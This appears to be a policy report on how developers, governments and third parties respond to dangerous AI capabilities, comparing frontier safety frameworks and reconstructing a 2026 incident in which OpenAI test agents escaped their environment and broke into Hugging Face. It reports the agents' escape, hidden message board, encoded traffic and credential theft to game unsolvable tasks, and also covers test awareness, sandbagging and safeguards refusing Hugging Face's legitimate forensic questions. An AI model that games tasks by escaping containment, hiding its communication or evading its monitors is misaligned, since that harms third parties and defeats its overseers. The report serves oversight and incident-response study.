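# Responding to dangerous capabilities in an AI model: what developers, governments and third parties can each do

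## What a dangerous capability is and who can act on one

A dangerous capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that could cause severe harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model acts without authorization. Finding unknown flaws in software and writing the code to attack them is one such capability. Guiding an untrained person toward a biological weapon would be another. The concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of companies train. When a dangerous capability turns up, someone has to confirm it, limit or stop the model, repair whatever the model could attack, and warn others. The model's developer, governments and third parties can each do different parts of this work, at different speeds.

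No agreed line separates impressive capabilities from dangerous ones. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) took their definition from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. It covers models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that can evade human control through deception. They call these capabilities "dual-use" because the same skill can often serve defenders. A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who would fix them. Many of the 66 experts they interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. A company that does not know what counts as dangerous may report too much or too little.

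A capability is also different from an incident. It can exist for months before anyone uses it for harm, so a response can begin before there are any victims.

### Models, weights and access

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can log or refuse any request and cut off any customer. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download and can't withdraw the model afterwards. Before any release, developers run a model for their own research, testing or coding. During this internal use, the model has no customers but already has its capabilities.

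Developers find dangerous capabilities through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards are measures that prevent people from misusing a model or keep the model itself within its limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for measures against misuse. A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

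Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, is a good example from cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of April 7, 2026, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who set the model to work overnight and woke up to a complete exploit, which is code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The model was not trained specifically for this, and the skill came quickly, along with general improvements in coding and reasoning. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced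 them 181 times. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

The evidence in biology is more mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using several AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Doing well on computer-based tasks does not establish that a novice could grow a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work in a randomized trial of 153 novices, and found that access to AI models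 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Whether the models of 2025 had a dangerous biological capability therefore depends on which measurement one trusts, and newer models have since surpassed those in both studies.

### What each actor has

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects frontier AI to cause some incidents despite safeguards, and treats resilience as a job for companies, governments and others alike.

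The developer has the weights, the logs of what the model did and the engineers who built it. It can restrict a model already in use without anyone's permission, through measures ranging from banning one user to shutting the model down completely.

Governments have legal authority and secret intelligence. The intelligence matters most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because agencies hold classified information on these threats that companies cannot see. The legal authority matters because a capability rarely stays with one company, and a developer can stop its own model but only a government can require competitors to check theirs.

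Third parties are everyone else, including auditors, researchers, hosting companies, customers, software maintainers and victims. They have independence, specialist skill and control over their own systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own machines and had begun a forensic reconstruction before the two companies started working together. It had to use models with published weights for the analysis because safeguards made proprietary models refuse questions about the attack.

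Outside investigators are less independent when the developer grants their access. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

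O'Brien and colleagues listed the possible responses in 2024, with a separate entry for compute providers, the firms that rent out the hardware that models run on. The table condenses their list.

| Actor | Kinds of response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Assess the impact; protect what is exposed; make policy; deal with other states | Order evaluations of comparable models; use the model to harden infrastructure; require better protection of weights; warn allies; tighten export controls |
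| Developers | Reduce the immediate risk; help build countermeasures | Restrict access; pause development or release; secure the weights; help governments find weaknesses |
| Compute providers | Add security; keep records; enforce rules | Guard weights against theft; watch for breaches of reporting rules; refuse to host a model; disable a system that misbehaves |
| Other firms | Varies with the danger | Improve the screening of DNA orders; use the model to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure |

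O'Brien and colleagues wrote these proposals mainly for the United States, before any of the cases of 2025 and 2026. Their list omits auditors, because they treat them as people who find and report capabilities. It also omits victims who defend their own systems, as Hugging Face did. The list still shows that some actors can respond faster than others. Only the developers' entry begins with immediate risk, while much of what governments can do (research, legislation, international agreements) takes months or years. A compute provider can also cut off computing power quickly, if it knows what is running on its machines.

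Even the faster government powers may not be ready when they are needed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud hardware, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. They rated government capabilities against a range of such scenarios and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Ratings were somewhat better for cyber and biological scenarios than for loss of control, because existing agencies could take on part of the work. This was a small pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

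### How much time there is

No response helps much if attackers get to the capability first. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time only if few hostile actors know the capability exists, or if those who know cannot reach a model that has it. Knowledge of the capability spreads through leaks, espionage or a public post that demonstrates what a released model can do. Hostile actors can gain access when someone steals the weights, when a developer publishes them too early, or when a company is careless about which employees may use the model. Over time, they gain access anyway as other developers train equally capable models.

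With Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced the capability publicly and relied on restricted access to keep it from attackers. More than 99% of the individual flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld their details. For some, they published cryptographic hashes, which let them prove later what they had found. But restricting access to one model delays attackers only for a limited time. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to actors less committed to safety. By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was warning that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match OpenAI's own.

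O'Brien and colleagues add a further condition in a footnote, that if the danger is people losing control of the model itself, security must be good enough to contain it. This was the condition that failed in the Hugging Face incident. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the damage did not require a hostile outsider to know about it or gain access to it.

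### Four parts of the delay

The main argument for looking to developers first is that time is short. A developer can examine the model without a warrant, a new law or anyone else's consent. It employs the people who understand the system, and it can change what its own servers do within the day. O'Brien and colleagues call the leading companies "uniquely placed to take immediate action". The argument holds only while the developer controls access, so *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) leaves published weights out of its account of what developers can do.

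Whether developers are the fastest to respond depends on when you start measuring. The delay between the first sign of danger and a working response has four parts: noticing the sign, confirming that the danger is real, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. This division is the report's own, and later sections add dates to it. Developers' access and expertise help them confirm the danger and carry out a decision faster, but don't guarantee that they will notice the sign or decide what to do quickly.

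**Noticing.** In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had full access to the models, servers and logs because they were its own. In late May one of its teams saw an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Early coverage, including The Decoder's, reported that both companies caught the attack at the same time, which OpenAI's later timeline does not support.

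O'Brien and colleagues warned in their 2023 framework that developers could face more monitoring data than they can handle, and that any alarm system has to trade off false alarms against missed detections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing before release could also miss a dangerous capability.

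A developer can confirm a dangerous capability more easily than an outsider can, because it can rerun a test, read the logs and have specialists check the result, while an outsider must first ask for access. Anthropic could repeat the Firefox experiment on its new model whenever it wanted. It also paid security contractors to check the model's reports of flaws, and in 89% of 198 reports they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. The developer's advantage is probably smaller in biology. Running an exploit on a test machine shows whether it works, but measuring how much a model helps a novice in biology requires long trials with people, and some of the knowledge needed to judge that help is classified.

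A company can know exactly what its model does and still hesitate to restrict it. Restricting a model costs money, damages the company's reputation, may bring legal trouble, and loses customers to competitors who do not restrict theirs. These losses grow as the model is more widely used. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will act more slowly once a model is built into many other products.

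A developer can also act before it has confirmed that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Several companies took similar precautions that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe the corresponding problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Rules agreed in advance would help both developers and governments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for tested incident playbooks for developers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators, on the grounds that existing playbooks do not fit frontier AI.

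Whoever runs a model's servers can usually act quickly on a decision to limit it. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, the day of its alert, and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. But limiting a model does not fix flaws in other people's software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic checks its reports by hand before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers, and allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. The speed of patching then depends on software companies and open-source maintainers, over whom Anthropic has no authority.

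## Setting triggers in advance and confirming a finding

A company deciding how to respond spends much of its time on questions it could have settled earlier: which finding is serious enough to act on, who may order a restriction, and whether customers have agreed to accept one. Developers answer some of these in a safety framework, a published document of thresholds, protections and decision rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The documents all include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add protections or stop.

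### A response plan in four stages

Frameworks deal mostly with when to act. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a plan in 2023 for how to respond, which they adapted from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. Its stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

During preparation, the company identifies plausible threats, sets the triggers for restricting a model, builds the tools to do it and decides who has the authority. It also agrees with customers on a fallback in case the service stops. Monitoring is continuous. Staff collect data on what the model can do and how people use it, look for anomalies, and pass worrying cases to whoever has the authority to act. Execution covers the decision to restrict the model and the steps that must immediately follow, such as telling regulators and switching critical users to the fallback. During recovery, engineers repair the model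 and restore service, and the company reviews what went wrong and revises its preparations.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with an invented company that raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that people are using agents built on the model to destabilize a small country, and other agents turn out to be searching for trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security operations center, a team that watches for trouble around the clock, learns of this from the press, and its manager alerts the chief information security officer. Following an existing playbook, they restore the old limit for everyone except customers, such as emergency services, that the company had exempted in advance. The company notifies its customers and the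 relevant government agencies, and lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking.

The hypothetical company can respond quickly because the restriction is small and reversible, and because someone had already drawn up the list of exempt customers. But it still learns of the misuse from journalists. This kind of preparation helps a company decide and act faster, but does much less to help it notice misuse.

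Restrictions also depend on contracts. A customer that has built a product on a model may object, or sue, if it suddenly loses access, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Some customers have more leverage than others. In February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its rules on military use, which prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities.

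### Thresholds and halting rules in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world's few specialists, perhaps hundreds, who can develop a new agent from design to dissemination. Another threshold applies to a model that companies rely on so heavily that sabotage by the model could raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

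The last is about automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would improve about 81-fold at the doubled rate.

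This version has no threshold for cyberattacks and, judging by the change log, neither did the one in force in April. Therefore, no published cyber threshold triggered Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of doing severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If OpenAI has not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, it is supposed to halt further development. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026),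 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the company's reason: the text dates mostly from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds. OpenAI still used the existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Its critical capability levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. The new version adds "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to warn that a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan, but if the model is still far from the critical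 level, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Threshold for cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| When to stop or hold back | Delay a highly capable model in two situations that depend on competitors | Halt development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No external deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable |
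| Effect of competitors | Decides whether the promise to delay applies | May lower requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Similar public models with few protections can make the added risk count as low |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an outside trust | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

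The halting rules have weakened most visibly at Anthropic. Until February 2026 the company had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay only if a model is "highly capable", meaning past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers what looks like the most common case, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak protections.

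Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, accepts that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google had already allowed themselves some flexibility. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to OpenAI's competitor clause in 2025, and Google writes that some of its protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

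Anthropic has also kept the freedom to pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026 so that safety and security could catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes legislation along the same lines. The pause and the Mythos Preview decision in April suggest that the company's larger restraints have come more from its leaders' discretion than from the halting rule.

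So it matters who the leaders are and who can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must also approve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the result, and a board committee oversees the process. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's April version, finds the governance section thin and the external accountability limited.

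### A trigger with two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

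OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to keep working for long periods without direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Critics replied that the text was not ambiguous.

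Whichever reading is right, the company both wrote the condition and interpreted it, while a finished model was waiting for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique written when the 2025 version appeared, had already pointed out that the framework's sections on safeguards generally left out how much assurance the company needed. It concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

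A trigger works better if staff can observe the event that sets it off and know what to do while they are still unsure what the event means. OpenAI's alarm rule after the Hugging Face incident has both features. Teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A dangerous capability is harder to identify than an alert because someone first has to find out what the model can do.

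### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score on a test can mean that the model lacks a skill, or that nobody gave it the tools, time or instructions to show it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. Google gives its models extra computing time and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, to test the systems that other people are likely to build. It concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and concludes that the tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it counts records of how far AI has sped up Google's own research as evidence.

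Careless testing can hide a capability. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists shortcomings it found in its testing in 2024. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, under which tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective computing power below the dangerous level. It did so because the science could not support such a precise margin.

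Safeguards also interfere with measurement. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and a user who gets around the refusal would then have the answer. Evaluators therefore also need versions of the model without its usual refusals and filters. Google first estimates what a model could contribute to harm with no protections, which it calls inherent risk, and later estimates the residual risk with the protections on. A company that measured only the protected model could miss a capability that would be available to anyone who stole the weights and removed the protections.

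Evaluators also have to allow for models that recognize a test. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) notes that test awareness was much higher in this model and that the evidence on how much it distorts the results is mixed.

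Specialists have to interpret this evidence because they can tell whether a test task resembles the hard part of a real attack or only the part that is easy to score. For example, OpenAI based its first warning about Astra on expert assessments as well as test results. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for weak points in it. Outside bodies also test some models.

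In biology, the most direct evidence comes from having people attempt laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, on tasks that together approximate producing a virus from its genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but even the widest gap, 69% against 55% in growing cells, was not statistically significant. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

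The laboratory work took place between June and August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By February 10, Anthropic had already published safety assessments of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A trial like this is too slow to help a developer decide whether to release a model it has just finished. It can still correct what the developer believes about an earlier generation of models, and it is probably the best check on whether the quick tests are informative.

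### Acting on doubt

A developer that decides before the evidence is complete can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. OpenAI missed a danger with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model because, by the account of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A false alarm leads a developer to restrict a model that would have done no harm, and biologists and security staff then find it refusing legitimate work. Hugging Face met similar refusals when it tried to analyse the attack. Extra monitoring is also expensive, with OpenAI's new system adding about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

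Whether it is worse to restrict a model unnecessarily or to fail to restrict a dangerous one depends on the restriction. A company can switch off an unnecessary classifier the next week, but no one can recall instructions for a weapon once the model has given them out. The case for acting before a finding is confirmed is therefore strong for narrow protections that are ready to use. It is weaker for a halt in training, which can delay a developer by weeks and may let a less careful competitor take the lead.

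In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 without confirming that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed ordinary protections only for a model sufficiently far from every threshold. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was that far from the weapons threshold, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stronger set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic had been building them since at least October 2024. If it had not started early, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk.

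On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, was more likely to give many people dangerous help than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

As models improved, developers could rule out dangerous capabilities in fewer of them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic now reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, rather than whether it can show that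 the model has not.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had already committed to keep its existing safeguards for non-novel weapons, but the judgement meant it did not yet have to extend them to a wider range of uses or brief policymakers on the most worrying new threats. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

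That doubt is hard to resolve because the threshold is hard to test. A trial with novices can test whether a model helps beginners, but the threat here is a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs and lacks only a world-class specialist. Nobody can recruit a few hundred such teams and randomly give some of them a model. A wrong answer would also do more harm, since Anthropic is concerned about weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Under the standard it applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5.2 was well short of the threshold, which is harder than judging that the model had not reached it.

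Anthropic was more cautious about automated research. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety document published with the model and dated November 9, it placed the model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a securities filing from the next day, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The company based that statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which its policy allows. The two documents are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers where the research is heading.

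The determination may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was written with access to the company's private data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again on July 8, and wrote in its change log that the point it was trying to capture had "proven difficult to operationalize".

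## Stopping a model inside the company

An unreleased model should be the easiest kind to stop. It has no customers, so the developer can stop it without breaking a contract or giving anyone notice, and doing so mainly disrupts the company's own research. But it can be hard to monitor, because evaluators test it without its usual refusals and filters and may run hundreds of copies at once. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates both points and is documented in unusual detail, mostly in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published on August 26.

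### What a company can switch off

The narrowest measure is to end the run, meaning the batch of training or testing in which the model is misbehaving. This does not stop the same model in other runs, and a colleague who hasn't heard about the problem may start the test again. The OpenAI models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find a software flaw and write a working exploit for it. Responders stopped the runs in progress and then blocked anyone at the company from launching new ones. OpenAI used ExploitGym to estimate how capable its models would be in an attacker's hands, so it lost that measurement just after finding out that it had underestimated one of them. Less risky cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically either.

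Cutting network access also contains any runs that responders have overlooked. But test environments need to download software packages, and some need web pages, so blocking all access stops a lot of harmless work. On July 20, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound connections from the research environment that hosted the tests. It later removed the internal service that supplied the packages.

Ending a run doesn't disable the passwords or keys an agent stole during it, so the company must also revoke credentials. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in internal storage and used it to regain administrator access. Responders have to find every such key, and some belong to other companies, which must do the revoking. Revocation is most disruptive when many programs share one credential, as many research jobs at OpenAI did, because each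 program needs a replacement before it can continue.

Locking the weights prevents anyone in the company from restarting the model. Engineers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a lock works only if it covers all of them. OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model mainly responsible to restricted storage, removed the copies from their usual research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggests that the company may have slowed or stopped research in this area as a result. A lock also makes it harder to study why the model behaved as it did.

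Stopping training is probably the most disruptive measure, because it interrupts work in progress and delays every project that builds on the model. But continuing can make the problem worse. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings in ways nobody intended. In one of the training runs behind the model responsible, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The stop also has to include models derived from the dangerous one, since they may have picked up the same behavior.

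Preserving logs is inexpensive but can conflict with the clean-up, because rebuilding a server can destroy the traces on it. OpenAI and Hugging Face both depended on traces they had saved. OpenAI kept the storage of a compromised internal service in early July. It later preserved files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and the Hugging Face credentials in those files led it to the break-in. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an external machine while it was stopping the attack, according to passages of its post-mortem quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Even good logs can be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding.

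### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's agents had plenty of computing time and rarely gave up, and many began looking for answers elsewhere. They exchanged notes on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved set. The agents left their test environment and, inferring that Hugging Face might host the solutions, broke into the company's production systems between July 11 and 13.

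Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which draws on METR's outside investigation. An internal research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used was mainly responsible, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

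The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small by comparison. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, which appear to be connected to the test and its solutions, and did not alter any public models or packages. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranks the incident as the most severe activity of its kind by its models.

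The table lists the signs and the responses by the number of days since May 26, when agents in training first used OpenAI's internal package service to reach the internet.

| Date (2026) | Event or response | Day |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet; around this time one OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 0 |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network; on-call staff let the test continue | 32 |
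| July 5 | After an outage and a new alert, OpenAI shuts down the compromised internal service and revokes the agents' credentials | 40 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | 42 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 43 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose security team cuts them off | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | 51 |
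| July 19 | A third alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the alert to Hugging Face and blocks the test across the company | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role | 56 |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports all work with this family of models shut down and the weights locked | 58 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 60 |
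| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down a checkpoint it had missed | 64 |

### Three chances to stop earlier

The team that saw the signs in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, was watching models in training, but what it saw did not lead to a halt. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, the company began training a new and very persistent model in the same environment on June 11, and that model could read messages left by earlier agents. OpenAI has confirmed in its own account that the agents behind the break-in came from a model trained while the message board and internet access were available. Stopping in May would therefore have closed a gap in the network and given the later model fewer chances to learn from what earlier agents had done.

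The second chance to stop the test came on June 27, when the security tool promptly detected the agents' activity. They had taken administrator control of the internal package service only the evening before. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skill, so staff have to judge whether an agent is attacking the assigned target or something else.

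Ending that one run would probably not have prevented the break-in two weeks later, which involved other runs and a route that the agents found after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. But a pause would have given someone a week to ask what the message board was for before the agents' activity caused an outage.

The service went down late on July 4. OpenAI staff opened a security incident on the evening of July 5 (UTC) and had a rebuilt service online less than six hours later. They removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the weakness that agents had used and reported it to the software's maker on July 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

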